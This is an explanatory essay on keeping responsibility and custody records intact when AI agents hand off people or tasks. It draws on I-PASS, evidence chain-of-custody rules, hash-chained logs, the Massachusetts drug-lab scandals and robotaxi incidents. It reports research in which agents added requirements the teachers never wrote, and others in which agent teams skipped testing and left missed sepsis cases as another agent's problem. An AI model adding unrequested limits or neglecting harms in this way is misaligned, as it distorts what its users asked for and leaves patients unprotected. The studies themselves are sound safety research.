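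Agents can also change a request while passing it on. In *Beyond Prompt-to-App*, Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026) followed six attempts to turn teachers' descriptions of classroom apps into software through a series of AI and rule-based stages. An early stage added requirements the teachers had not written, such as an administrator's review, and later stages sometimes replaced a distinctive teaching idea with a more standard one. Two drafts passed the automatic check of their format and security even though it was unclear whether they matched the teacher's request. Six attempts are too few to estimate how often this happens. But they show why a valid format is not enough, since a message to the car could have every field filled in and still name the wrong person.

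Read-back could catch some of these changes if the recipient does more than copy the message, since a program can return a perfect copy without using any of it. So the clinic's agent should ask the car's agent for its plan, including the address, the person it will release the woman to, and what it will do if he isn't there. Ordinary code can compare the first two with the original instructions, and a nurse could read the third.

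### Nine agents and nobody in charge of safety

The brother and sister's other mistake, each leaving the job to the other, also has a parallel in software. Social psychologists call it *diffusion of responsibility* when people do less about a problem because others could deal with it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether teams of AI agents behave similarly.

In their main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 of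 them to reach 95%. That would bring the average to $1,445 even if the program discharged everyone else.

In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders that used the same model as the manager and could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about three points. A family therefore can't assume that an agent that is careful alone will be careful in a team, or that a more capable model will solve the problem.

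The team agents were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they often did not discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it, and some treated it as another agent's problem. Each was keeping to its assigned task, which is often right. For example, few families would want a car's agent to change their mother's prescriptions. But if every agent keeps to its own task, somebody has to be responsible for the overall result.

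The researchers tried several remedies on the sepsis task.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| A group chat for all nine agents | Helped somewhat with two models |
| Review of each coder's work, by other coders, separate reviewers or the manager | Did not close the gap |
| The same reviews, with instructions to consider safety | Did not close the gap |
| Telling every coder that it is personally responsible for safety | Did not close the gap |
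| Telling coders to report concerns to the manager | Did not close the gap |
| A safety document written by the manager | Helped a little, inconsistently |
| One coder as safety lead, free to change anyone's work | Worked with three models, less evenly with two |
| Safety document and safety lead together | Reliably matched the single agent |

Making one coder responsible often worked, while making every coder responsible worked less often, even though both instructions stress safety and let coders fix problems outside their own part. Asking the brother and sister to "keep an eye on Mum between you" is like making every coder responsible, whereas naming one of them until eight o'clock is like making one coder responsible.

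There is reasonable evidence that diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis result. Across all five models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. The safety document seems to have worked differently, since it barely changed how often agents tested or noticed problems. It probably just made them more cautious.

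This analysis has some weaknesses. Another AI model judged from the transcripts what the agents had done, with access to each run's outcome. The researchers told it to rely only on passages it could quote, but the outcome may still have influenced its judgments. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models came from one company, and all the agents were cooperating. The clinic's agent and the car's agent may come from different companies with different interests, which could make the problem worse.

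### Keeping responsibility along a chain

The clinic's trip involves a longer chain, because the daughter's agent asks the car company's agent for a ride, and that agent instructs the car. Tomašev and colleagues propose a strict rule for such chains, under which an agent remains accountable for the whole task it accepted, even if an agent it brought in is at fault. If the car leaves the woman at the wrong house, the company's agent has to answer to the daughter's agent, though a court may decide differently about who pays.

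The daughter's agent can't watch the car directly, so under the framework the company's agent monitors it and sends a signed report up the chain. The daughter's agent then has to judge how well the company checks its cars, perhaps with help from an outside body that has certified those checks. This saves a lot of work, but each report can lose information, just as a handoff does. The paper gives the example of a report that lists a subtask as completed with a quality score of 0.87. The daughter couldn't tell from a score like that whether her brother was at the door.

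Under the framework, an agent should also make sure, before delegating a task, that somebody can check the result. If nobody can, it should divide the task into smaller ones that somebody can check. "Look after my mother this evening" is hard to check, while "meet the car at half past four" and "give her the tablet at six" are much easier. However, a list of smaller tasks may omit something that a sensible person would have done without being told.

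Tomašev and colleagues propose adding a *liability firebreak* at certain points in a long chain. The agent there must either take full responsibility for everything that happens further along, or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. If the agent in the clinic example stopped, it would have to ask the daughter, and somebody would have to stay with her mother until the daughter answered.

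These are all proposals. The paper reports no experiments, and it describes its suggested additions to existing protocols as illustrations. Some of the components exist, including digital signatures and A2A's status updates, but nobody has shown that the whole framework makes handoffs safer. The results with a safety lead support the paper's emphasis on clear roles, but they provide no evidence for its more elaborate ideas, such as having agents post a financial bond before they start work. The paper's strongest method of checking, a mathematical proof that a computation ran correctly, can't show that a woman is safely indoors.

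Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting a person into a chain just to take the blame. The brother would be in that position if he tapped "I accept" on the car's screen and only later learned about the tablet and the stove. Asking him to confirm every small step would be little better, because people who get too many requests start approving them without reading.

### A message for the brother

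The clinic's agent could adapt I-PASS into a short message and send it to the number that the daughter supplied, before the car leaves.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Condition | Your mother has had her scan and the nurse is happy for her to go home. She is more confused than usual this afternoon. |
| Needs | She takes one tablet from the blue box at six. She has not had today's yet. She needs an arm on the front steps. |
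| Risks | She may try to cook, so please don't leave her alone with the stove. If she refuses the tablet, or you miss six o'clock, ring the nurse line before giving it. |
| Open tasks | The clinic will ring your sister tomorrow with the result. You don't need to do anything about this. |
| Contacts | Your sister, who will be home at eight, and the nurse line, which is open all night. Both numbers are below. |
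| Acceptance | You will be responsible for your mother from when she gets out of the car until your sister takes over. Do you agree? Please reply in your own words with what you will do at six, what you will do if she refuses the tablet, and how long you can stay. |

The message leaves out the reason for the scan, because the brother can look after her without knowing it. The car's agent needs only the address, the brother's name, the warning about the steps and instructions in case he isn't there, so it should get nothing about the tablet.

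The agent should ask the son for his agreement twice. It should first ask while his mother is still at the clinic, so that a nurse can look after her if he says no. A yes at that point is a promise, and he accepts responsibility only at the kerb, after the car has checked who he is. The agent needs to ask just one question there because he has already read the details. It should keep the message and both replies. At eight he has to hand over to his sister, telling her whether their mother took the tablet and hearing her say that she is taking over.

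His reply may reveal a problem that neither the clinic nor his sister knew about. Suppose he writes that he will give their mother the tablet at six, ring the nurse line if she refuses it, and leave at seven to collect his son. He has understood everything and agreed to help, but their mother would be alone for an hour. Because the agent learns this before the car sets off, it can still ask the daughter to come home earlier or find someone else she trusts to stay until eight.

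## Recording each transfer

The morning after the scan, the daughter finds her mother's tablet still in the blue box. Her brother remembers leaving before six, when she got home. She remembers getting home at eight. Their mother can't say who is right. The agent could settle the argument with a *custody record*, an ordered list of who held what, from when to when, and who released it to whom. Police forces and laboratories already keep such records for objects, and agents can learn from their methods and failures.

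### What police do with a bag of powder

An officer who seizes a bag of white powder puts it in an evidence bag with a seal that tears visibly if anyone opens it. She labels the bag with a unique number, writes down the date, time and place, and signs. An evidence officer then signs for it and locks it in a store that few people can enter. Whoever later takes the bag out or puts it back signs and adds the time. At the trial, the signatures show who had the bag on any given day, and the seal shows whether anyone opened it.

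The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence* (2011) requires only enough evidence "to support a finding" that an item is what the lawyer offering it claims, so American federal courts don't insist on a perfect set of signatures. In a drug case, the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could believe that the powder in court is the defendant's, and the jury decides whether it is. The drafting committee listed testimony about custody, from the arrest through the laboratory to the trial, as one way to identify narcotics. An item's distinctive features can also be enough to identify it.

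The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered clothes that prosecutors said belonged to a man called Wilson. An officer had seen him wearing the same distinctive sweatshirt when he was arrested, and the underwear had his name inside the waistband. The court held that any gaps in the custody record affected how much weight the clothes deserved, not whether the jury could see them. A gap is harder to make up for when the evidence has no identifying features, as with a bag of powder.

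State courts take a similar view. The Michigan Courts' *Admission of Physical Evidence*, a guide for judges, advises that a gap in the chain of custody doesn't automatically exclude an item, but the prosecution must still lay an adequate foundation. The Texas Court of Appeals accepted a DVD of video clips with no proven chain of custody because a witness testified that it was an exact copy. Evidence of tampering or fraud could have changed the result. This approach seems sensible, since a missing signature is more often a clerical error than a sign that someone swapped the item, and the other side can still point out the gap to the jury.

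An agent that controls a car door should be stricter than a court about a missing signature. A court considers the gap months later, when it can question witnesses but can't change what happened. An agent that discovers before a handoff that nobody signed for the previous one can still stop and call someone.

### A urine sample and five copies of a form

American truck drivers, pilots and other transport workers in safety-sensitive jobs must take drug tests, and a mix-up could end a worker's career. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2000), which the government has often amended. The Department of Transportation's *DOT Urine Specimen Collection Procedures Guidelines* (2026) explains them to the people who collect the samples.

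1. The collector checks the worker's photo ID herself, even if a receptionist has already seen it. She can't accept a photocopy or a colleague's word.
2. She checks that the number printed on the custody form matches the number on the bottle seals.
3. The worker gives her the sample. She reads its temperature within four minutes and looks for signs of tampering. Both of them try to keep it in sight until she has sealed it.
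4. She pours at least 30 millilitres into bottle A and 15 into bottle B, puts a seal over each cap and writes the date on it. The worker initials the seals once they are on the bottles.
5. The worker signs a certification statement. The collector signs another, with the date, the time and the name of the courier service.
6. She seals the bottles in a bag with one copy of the form, and ships it within 24 hours or on the next business day.

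The form has five copies, which go to the laboratory, the doctor who reviews the result, the collector, the employer and the worker. The collector can't correct the copies once she has given them out and the worker has left. If somebody later changes the time on one copy, that copy will no longer match the other four.

Separate copies also let each person receive different information. The laboratory may receive only Copy 1. The Department of Transportation's *Revised CCF 2026* (2026), a notice about the latest version of the form, lists the worker's telephone number, email address and birthdate as fields on the other four copies.

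The rules treat mistakes according to how much doubt they create. If the numbers on the bottle and the form differ, the laboratory must stop testing. If the collector printed her name but forgot to sign, the laboratory continues testing while it tries to correct the omission, and rejects the sample only if it can't. An agent could likewise stop a handoff when the recipient's name doesn't match, but continue when a clinic has left out the nurse's extension number.

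Couriers don't sign the form. The guidelines tell them not to add custody entries, because the container they carry is sealed. The Federal Register (2000) also published a proposal to replace the collector's three signatures with one, since the collector's statement already covered the time she had the sample. Fewer signatures mean fewer opportunities for mistakes, and the seals still show whether anyone has opened the bottles.

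The car, unlike the courier, should make an entry when the woman gets in, whenever the door opens, and when she gets out. She can't be sealed as a delivery can, and she may look the same when she gets home even if the car stopped for half an hour or opened its door to a stranger.

### Fingerprints for files

Somebody can alter a file without leaving a visible mark, so investigators who seize a phone usually copy its contents and run both the original and the copy through a *hash function*. This calculation turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, or *hash*. If the hashes match, they can examine the copy and leave the original alone.

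ISO/IEC 27037, an international guideline on handling digital evidence, combines this check with a custody record. The record should identify the item and list who had access to it, when and where, and who took it out of storage and why. It should also describe any unavoidable change, the justification for it, and the name of the person responsible. Leaving a phone switched on can change its contents, for example when a new message arrives.

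A hash can also protect the custody record itself. In a *tamper-evident log*, each entry's hash covers both the new record and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here, record(i) is the text of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the hash stored with that entry.

Real hash functions take too long to work out by hand, but a toy version shows how the chain works. It takes the time of an entry as a four-digit number, adds seven times the previous hash, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has nothing before it, so its previous hash is 0.

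| Entry | Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16:02, nurse releases the woman to the car | 7 × 0 + 1602 = 1602 | 602 |
| 2 | 16:31, car refuses to release her to a neighbour | 7 × 602 + 1631 = 5845 | 845 |
| 3 | 17:08, car releases her to her son, who accepts | 7 × 845 + 1708 = 7623 | 623 |
| 4 | 20:04, son releases her to her daughter, who accepts | 7 × 623 + 2004 = 6365 | 365 |

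This record settles at least part of the argument about the tablet. It shows that the son was responsible for his mother at six o'clock, but it doesn't show whether he offered it to her.

The woman also spent 37 minutes in the car outside her house. Suppose the car company changes the time in entry 2 to 16:58 to make the wait look like ten minutes. Anyone who repeats the calculation for entry 2 now gets 872 instead of 845. If the company replaces 845 with 872, the hash in entry 3 is wrong, because the calculation now gives 812 instead of 623. Replacing 623 with 812 changes the last hash from 365 to 688. So the company can't hide one change without recalculating every hash from that entry on.

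The toy function would be useless in practice because it ignores everything except the time and has so few possible results that changing 16:31 to 06:31 still gives 845. Real logs often use a function called SHA-256, which covers every character of the record and has about 10^77 possible results. Nobody has published two different records that give the same result.

### Why somebody else must hold the newest hash

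A computer can recalculate a million hashes in seconds. If the car company keeps the only copy of the log, it can change entry 2, recalculate the rest, and end up with a log that passes every check.

The simplest defence is for the car to send the latest hash to the daughter's phone after each entry. If she received 365 at 8:04 and the log ends in 688 the next morning, she knows somebody has changed it. She can also give the hash to the clinic or a friend, who can't learn anything about the trip from it.

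She needs the newest hash, because an older one protects only the entries up to that point. If she has only 845, the company could delete entries 3 and 4 and show her a shorter log that matches. The outsiders should also compare hashes with each other occasionally, in case the company shows the clinic one log and the daughter another.

Nelson's draft standard, which proposes signed delegation receipts, also specifies a log of those receipts and the agent's actions. According to the draft, the log's hash chain makes it impossible to insert or delete a record without leaving an inconsistency that a monitor can detect. That is true only if the monitor has kept a later hash or some other evidence from outside the company. The draft requires such evidence by having an independent service timestamp each entry. If the company rewrote entry 2 the next day, the new timestamp would show the later date.

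A long simple chain is slow to check. To prove that entry 3 is in the company's log, the son may have to recalculate the hashes of thousands of later entries, and he would see other families' records while doing so. A *Merkle tree* avoids both problems by combining the hashes in pairs.

With four entries, the company hashes each entry, giving L1, L2, L3 and L4. It combines L1 and L2 into another hash, A, and L3 and L4 into B. Finally, it combines A and B into a single hash called the *root*, which the daughter keeps. To prove that his entry, the third, is there, the son needs only the entry, L4 and A. He hashes the entry to get L3, combines it with L4 to get B, and combines A with B to get the root. If his result matches his sister's, the company hasn't removed or changed his entry.

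Doubling the length of the log adds one hash to this proof. For a log with 1,048,576 entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, already works this way, and Nelson recommends a compatible format for agents.

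### What an agent should write down

Current proposals for agent logs provide some of what a custody record needs. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) proposes such a log for American federal agencies. Whenever an agent passes on a task, a central service checks the request and signs a token that includes the hash of the previous token. An auditor can start from any action and follow the hashes back to the person who first authorised it.

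| Custody record | Entry 3 of the trip | Nelson's action log, required fields | Patil's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the previous entry | Hash of entry 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Who or what changed hands | A code for the mother | No separate field | No separate field |
| Releasing party and recipient | The car and her son | The agent's signature and a destination | Sending and receiving agents |
| Authority | The daughter's token for this trip | Hash of the user's receipt | Permitted actions and previous token |
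| Checks on the recipient | Face matched, daughter confirmed by phone at 17:05 | No | No |
| What the recipient was told | Hash of the message about the tablet | Hash of the data sent | Description of the task |
| Acceptance | The son's reply and signature | No | No |
| Time and place | 17:08, outside the house | Time from an independent service | Expiry time only |
| Result | Released | Type of action | No |

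Both proposals are mainly about permission. Neither requires the recipient to say that he has taken over, so the clinic would have to add that requirement itself.

The entry should describe the check the agent made, rather than just read "verified". For a call, it should include the number the agent dialled. The advisory committee's note to Rule 901 treats a caller's own statement of who he is as insufficient to identify him, but gives more credit to an outgoing call to the number the telephone company assigned to that person.

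Patil's proposal also requires the receiving agent on one token to be the sending agent on the next. A custody record can use the same rule for people. If entry 3 leaves the woman with her son and entry 4 has a neighbour handing her to the daughter, a transfer is missing. The agent can find this by comparing two names, and ask the son about it that evening while he still remembers.

Refused handoffs need entries too. Entry 2 shows that the car was still responsible for the woman between 16:31 and 17:08. Without it, the company might claim that the neighbour had taken over. Somebody should also investigate if the same man is refused several times in a month, because he could be an impostor or a regular helper the family has forgotten to list.

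Patil's central service signs a token only after a request passes its checks, so a refused request produces no token. Nelson's log could include a refusal if the software treated it as a type of action, but the draft doesn't list refusals among the required fields. The drug-test rules are better because they require the collector to note the time of each failed attempt to give a sample. If the worker refuses to initial the seals, the collector records the refusal and completes the collection anyway.

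An agent should also record unanswered calls and visits to empty houses. If an entry contains a mistake, the agent should add a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place, so that a reader can see what the agent had on record when it acted.

### Forged initials in Massachusetts

The Hinton laboratory in Boston tested drugs that the police had seized, and it had good custody rules on paper. Han (2012), the director responsible for the laboratory, described them in letters to a district attorney. When a chemist took samples for testing, an evidence officer entered the date and both their initials in a log book, and the chemist had to initial the entry in front of the officer. The laboratory also kept a separate record on a computer. After testing a sample, the chemist initialled a card attached to it.

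On 16 June 2011, an evidence officer noticed that the computer didn't show a sample as assigned to the chemist named on its card. The same was true of other samples in the batch, and the log book had no entry for the transfer. Supervisors confirmed on 20 June that the entries were missing. When they looked again on 21 June, somebody had filled in the entries, which covered 90 samples.

An inquiry by the Massachusetts Department of Public Health found that the chemist, Annie Dookhan, had forged custody documents for the 90 samples, though she denied any wrongdoing at the time. A tamper-evident log with independent timestamps would have been useful. Dookhan could still have added entries on 21 June, but she couldn't have backdated them by a week.

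The same log would have been little help against the rest of Dookhan's misconduct, which included tampering with samples and making up test results. If a chemist enters "cocaine" without testing the powder, the hash function works just as well as it would on a true result. The log can show that nobody has changed the entry since the chemist made it, but not that the entry was true.

In April 2017 the state's highest court announced that it would vacate 21,587 drug cases because of Dookhan, according to the Innocence Project's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court to Vacate 21,587 Drug Conviction Cases* (2017). She had handled about 40,000 cases and admitted tampering in at least two dozen. The court dismissed so many more largely because nobody could reliably tell which of her other results were sound.

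A second scandal involved Sonja Farak, a chemist at the state's laboratory in Amherst, who stole drugs from it and used them at work. The American Civil Liberties Union estimated that a first court order dismissed 11,162 convictions in 7,690 cases, New England Public Media (2018) reported. The court later extended the dismissals to every conviction based on drugs that the laboratory had tested from 2009 until it closed in January 2013, even if another chemist had tested them. NBC Boston put the total at more than 24,000 convictions in 16,449 cases. Together, the two scandals led to about 38,000 dismissed cases.

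The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) concluded that Dookhan was the only chemist who had acted dishonestly. But it found that the log book sometimes lacked the chemist's initials, the officer's, or both, and that staff had no system for documenting such discrepancies. Quality control focused on whether the equipment worked rather than whether the chemists did their work properly.

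### How to catch a false entry

One remedy is to require each side to sign with its own private key. A digital signature is harder to forge than initials because the car company would need the son's key, so it couldn't claim on its own that he had taken his mother at 17:08. This works less well if the two sides collude or if the son signs whatever appears on the screen.

Sensors can provide evidence that doesn't come from the person making the entry. If the log records that the woman left the car at 17:08 but a seat sensor still detects somebody at 17:20, the agent can ring her son to ask where she is. The sensor should sign its own readings and send a copy outside the car, because a fault in the car's computer could otherwise produce both a false entry and a matching false reading. Even an accurate reading that the seat is empty doesn't show who helped her out of it.

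At Hinton, the evidence officer found the missing transfer by comparing two records that should have agreed. After every trip, an agent can likewise compare the clinic's record of when the woman left, the car's record of its journey and the son's reply. The comparison is useful only if each party writes its own record, because a copy will always match the original, as Mrs E's wristband did.

Spot audits compare a log entry with what it describes. Farak's misconduct came to light in January 2013 when an evidence officer noticed that two samples were missing, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Attorney General's *Investigative Report Pursuant to Commonwealth v. Cotto* (2016). The officer and her supervisor found the evidence bags at Farak's work station and retested the contents. One sample that Farak had reported as positive contained no controlled substance, which checking the log's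 hashes would not have revealed.

A car company could audit trips by calling a random 5% of recipients the next day and asking who arrived and when. If the calls always expose a false entry, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false entries is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 5% for one false entry and about 99% for 90, the number of samples in Dookhan's batch. Such audits should catch a company that often falsifies its records, but would probably miss a single false entry about this woman.

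People affected by a record can help choose what to audit. A transport worker whose bottle A tests positive can ask for a second laboratory to test bottle B, which still has its original seal. The daughter could have a similar right to ask for an independent check of any trip that worries her. If she is mistreating her mother, she won't ask, so the independent person her mother chose should have the same right.

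Somebody also has to act on the results of a check. Hinton's evidence officer reported the missing transfer immediately, but the health commissioner's office didn't learn of it until December, and the district attorney didn't until February, more than seven months after the report. The managers thought the test results were unaffected and didn't understand the legal importance of the breach. An agent could avoid this delay by reporting every mismatch to the family, the clinic and the car company at the same time.

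Delay also makes the audit much larger. In a later report, the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General describes an eighteen-month review of more than 15,000 samples that the Hinton laboratory had tested over a decade.

### Keeping the proof and deleting the details

A log of a child's journeys could show where she sleeps each night of the week, which a parent barred by a court from seeing her could use to find her. A log of the woman's trips could reveal how often she goes to a memory clinic. If nobody can delete an entry without breaking the chain, this information may last far longer than anyone needs it. European Union law also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased.

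The usual solution is to keep names and details in an ordinary database and put only their hashes in the log. While the details exist, anyone with access can check them against the log. The agent deletes the details when the family no longer needs them, and the chain stays intact because the hashes remain in the log.

Hashing alone isn't enough to hide a simple fact, however. Only about 36,500 dates of birth are possible in the past hundred years, so a computer can hash all of them in less than a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the agent can add a long random number to the details before hashing them and store that number in the database. Once the agent deletes both the details and the number, nobody can practically recover the details from the hash.

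Nelson's draft requires each log entry to include a hash of the submitter's public key. If the daughter uses the same key every time and the log is public, a stranger could see how often she arranges something, even without knowing her name. She could use a new key for each trip, but then the agent would need a private list of her keys.

Deciding how long to keep the details is harder. Under the drug-test rules, the collector keeps her copy for at least 30 days. The laboratory keeps its records for two years and a sample that tested positive for at least one year. During those periods the worker, among others, can ask the laboratory in writing to keep either longer. These limits suit an adult who learns the result quickly and can object. The woman with dementia may never object, and a child may not understand until she is grown up that somebody handed her to the wrong person.

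One possibility is to delete the details of a routine trip after a few months unless somebody has raised a concern. Details of refusals, mismatches and complaints would be kept longer, in a sealed file that neither the daughter nor the car company could open alone. Deleting routine records would lose some evidence of mistreatment that nobody noticed at the time. But keeping everything would create a detailed history of every child and patient who used the service, including the great majority who got home without trouble.

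The neighbour deserves some privacy as well. He only offered an arm, and he never agreed to have his data stored. The agent has to record that it refused somebody at 16:31 and why, but it doesn't need to keep a scan of his face for years. If the daughter confirms that evening that he was only trying to help, the agent can delete the scan straight away.

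## What to do when no verified recipient is there

At 16:31 the car outside the woman's house would not release her to the neighbour, and her son didn't arrive until 17:08. For 37 minutes the agent had a confused passenger, and nobody there had permission to take her. Doing nothing was also risky, because she might have become frightened, needed the toilet or opened the door.

An agent with no verified recipient has six main options. One is to use an *interim custodian*, who looks after a person or thing for a short time without gaining authority to decide anything else.

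| Option | What it needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | A safe place to sit, ideally with a companion | Nobody knows how long the wait will be |
| Contact the proxy | A number the agent already holds | The daughter is on a flight, or is herself the danger |
| Use a second named recipient | Somebody who has already agreed | He is away too |
| Return to the start | The clinic's promise to take her back | The clinic has closed |
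| Use an interim custodian | A staffed place, such as a day centre | Nobody there knows what she needs |
| Call emergency services | Accurate facts for the dispatcher | Help comes late, or frightens her |

Waiting and calling emergency services are the only options that don't require someone's agreement in advance, so an agent whose designers planned nothing will end up doing one or the other. Even taking the person back to the clinic requires the clinic's agreement. In Johnny Ensley's case, the nursing home refused to take him back.

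The agent can also combine options. When a flight is delayed, Delta's staff stay with the child and keep calling the named contacts until one answers. Similarly, the car could wait while the agent calls the daughter and her brother at the same time.

### Comparing a wrong release with a longer wait

A simple rule can help the agent choose. If *p* is the chance that the recipient is wrong, *H* is the harm that would result, and *C* is the cost and danger of holding on, the agent should release the person only when

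p × H < C

Suppose the agent measures harm in points. Handing the woman to somebody who would rob her or leave her alone causes 1,000 points of harm on average, and the agent estimates a 5% chance that the neighbour would do either. The expected harm of releasing her to him is therefore 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 points.

Twenty minutes alone in the parked car counts as 10 points of harm for her distress. The 2% chance that she gets out and wanders off, which would count as 1,000 points, adds another 20. If her daughter is 20 minutes away, the expected harm of waiting is 30 points, and the car should keep her until her daughter arrives.

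If nobody answers the phone and the agent expects to wait an hour, the penalty for waiting is 90 points. The rule would now favour the neighbour, but only because it compares just two options. Taking her back to the clinic might carry a penalty of 40 points for a tiring second journey. Waiting for a friend who has agreed to help and is ten minutes away would carry a penalty of 15 points for the wait and perhaps 1 for the small chance that he is unsuitable.

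| Option | Daughter 20 minutes away | Expected wait of an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Release her to the neighbour | 50 | 50 |
| Wait outside the house | 30 | 90 |
| Return to the clinic | 40 | 40 |
| Wait for the friend | 16 | 16 |

A quick check is often better than any of these. Spending two minutes ringing the daughter loses 3 points. If she says that she sent the neighbour and that he knows what to do, *p* might fall to 0.5%, and releasing her would lose only 5 more. In the car company's example, a failed photo check leaves *p* at only about 1.4%, which also justifies a call but not a long wait.

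The agent should count only the time still to come. If the car has waited 40 minutes and the daughter is five minutes away, the penalty for the remaining wait is 7.5 points, however unpleasant the first 40 minutes were.

Now suppose the woman collapses in the car and stops breathing. The agent calls an ambulance, which is eight minutes away, and the neighbour offers to start chest compressions. Suppose that doing nothing until the crew arrives raises her chance of dying by 40 percentage points, and that a death counts as a loss of 100,000 points. Keeping the door locked then has an expected loss of 40,000 points, while letting the neighbour in would lose 1,000 even if he were certain to be the wrong person. The car should unlock at once, because no identity check could change that decision. The agent should tell the daughter what is happening but not wait for her permission.

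In this case, the neighbour gets access to the woman but does not become responsible for her. Responsibility passes to the ambulance crew when they take over, and the agent still has to tell them about her dementia and her tablet.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody has good data on how often a neighbour who offers to help is dangerous. But the agent doesn't need to know *p* exactly. With a 20-minute wait, the two sides are equal when *p* is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%, so the agent only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that. Deciding who should set the other numbers is harder. A car company loses money while its car is parked, and if it included that loss in *C*, its cars would release people sooner. So the family or a regulator should set those numbers, and leave out the company's lost fares.

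### Bus drivers, hospitals and brokers

Many American school districts already apply a version of this rule to their buses. A driver can't leave a kindergarten child at a stop unless a parent or another approved adult is there. Otherwise, the driver keeps the child on board, finishes the route and takes her back to school while the office calls her family. This is easy to do because an adult is already on the bus and the school is usually still open. The details vary by district, and older children can generally walk home alone.

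A driverless bus could follow the same route back to the school, but with no adult on board. If it also arrived after the school had closed, the child would be no better off than at the stop. The agent would have to ask the school to keep someone there until the last child is home.

Hospitals face a harder decision when a patient's home is empty. Many patients live alone and want to go home, and keeping them in hospital because no relative is there to meet them would be insulting and expensive. An empty house is dangerous mainly for someone who can't safely be alone in it. A key safe can increase the danger for such a patient, because a locked door would have made the crew stop and ask questions. The ambulance staff who left Joyce Wright in a stranger's house used a key safe to get in.

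Before leaving the ward, the transport crew therefore needs instructions on whether the patient may be left alone and, if not, where to take her if nobody answers the door. Returning her to the ward is reasonable only if the staff have kept a bed or chair for her. Otherwise she may spend the night in an emergency department corridor, and *C* would be much higher than the hospital assumed.

A payment is easier to hold than a person. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has two rules for customers who may be unable to protect themselves. Rule 4512 requires a broker to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, whom it can call if it is worried about the customer. The customer can decline to name anyone. Rule 2165 lets the broker temporarily hold a payment if it reasonably believes somebody is financially exploiting a customer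 who is 65 or older, or a younger adult with an impairment.

Being named by the customer doesn't by itself let a trusted contact withdraw money or give orders. This makes the role useful when the proxy may be stealing from the customer. If a daughter acting as proxy asks the broker to send her mother's savings to a boyfriend, the broker can hold the payment and call the old friend her mother named as trusted contact. The rule also lets the broker avoid notifying anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

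Under FINRA's default, a broker normally pays unless it has a reason for suspicion, because most withdrawals are legitimate and customers need their money. The school bus driver does the opposite and keeps the child unless the right adult appears, because a five-year-old alone on a pavement is in danger whatever anyone's intentions. An agent that manages both the woman's money and her journeys needs a different default for each.

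Holding a payment can also do harm. The payment may be the deposit on a care home place that the mother will lose if the money is late. So the agent should ask what the payment is for and when it is due before deciding how long it can safely wait.

### Riders who do not answer

Robotaxi companies have remote staff who can speak to riders through the car. If a rider doesn't reply when the car arrives, she may be asleep, deaf, wearing headphones, drunk or having a stroke. Staff may not be able to tell which from the camera. In early 2023, San Francisco officials complained that Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, had called 911 about unresponsive riders who turned out to be asleep.

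Calling an ambulance quickly makes sense for the rider, because a few minutes can matter a great deal after a stroke and an unnecessary visit from paramedics is merely embarrassing. But an ambulance sent to a sleeping rider isn't available to someone else. The company doesn't bear that harm, so it may not consider it.

The car can reduce false alarms by trying several signals first. It could speak, turn on the lights, sound a chime and ring the rider's phone, all within a minute. If she still doesn't move, the staff should ask for an ambulance. They should ask sooner if she shows signs of illness, such as laboured breathing.

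A voice from the ceiling may frighten or confuse the woman with dementia, and she may not answer even if she is well. If the booking contains a short note about this, the remote worker can use her name, mention her daughter and watch for movement instead of relying on a reply.

### The teenagers in San Mateo

In July 2026, Waymo, one of the largest robotaxi companies, handed two 15-year-old riders to the police in San Mateo, California. A Waymo representative told the police that the car's internal camera showed passengers who seemed drunk and were firing what looked like a gun out of the window (Katsuyama, 2026, *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns*). The car waited in a car park until officers arrived (Police1, 2026, *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police*).

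The guns were toys that fired soft water beads. ABC News' *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (2026) reports that police searched the car, detained both teenagers and concluded they had been drinking. During the stop, officers could talk to a Waymo representative through the car's communication system.

There is a good safety argument for what Waymo did. Its staff could see something that looked like a gun, and they couldn't ask the riders to hand it over. If it was real, a passer-by might have died. Even a small chance of that would outweigh the harm of stopping two teenagers who had toys. The teenagers were also in danger because they were hanging out of the windows, as a bystander's photographs showed. A human taxi driver would probably have pulled over too, and many would have rung the police.

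The privacy argument depends largely on how Waymo found out. Its support page lists the cameras' purposes as keeping cars clean, finding lost property and helping in emergencies. Staff may occasionally watch live video in "more urgent circumstances". That roughly prepares riders for an employee checking the video after a passer-by reports guns, but not for software or staff routinely watching every rider for bad behaviour. Waymo didn't answer ABC News' questions about how it learned of the behaviour or whether it told the teenagers that it was stopping the car.

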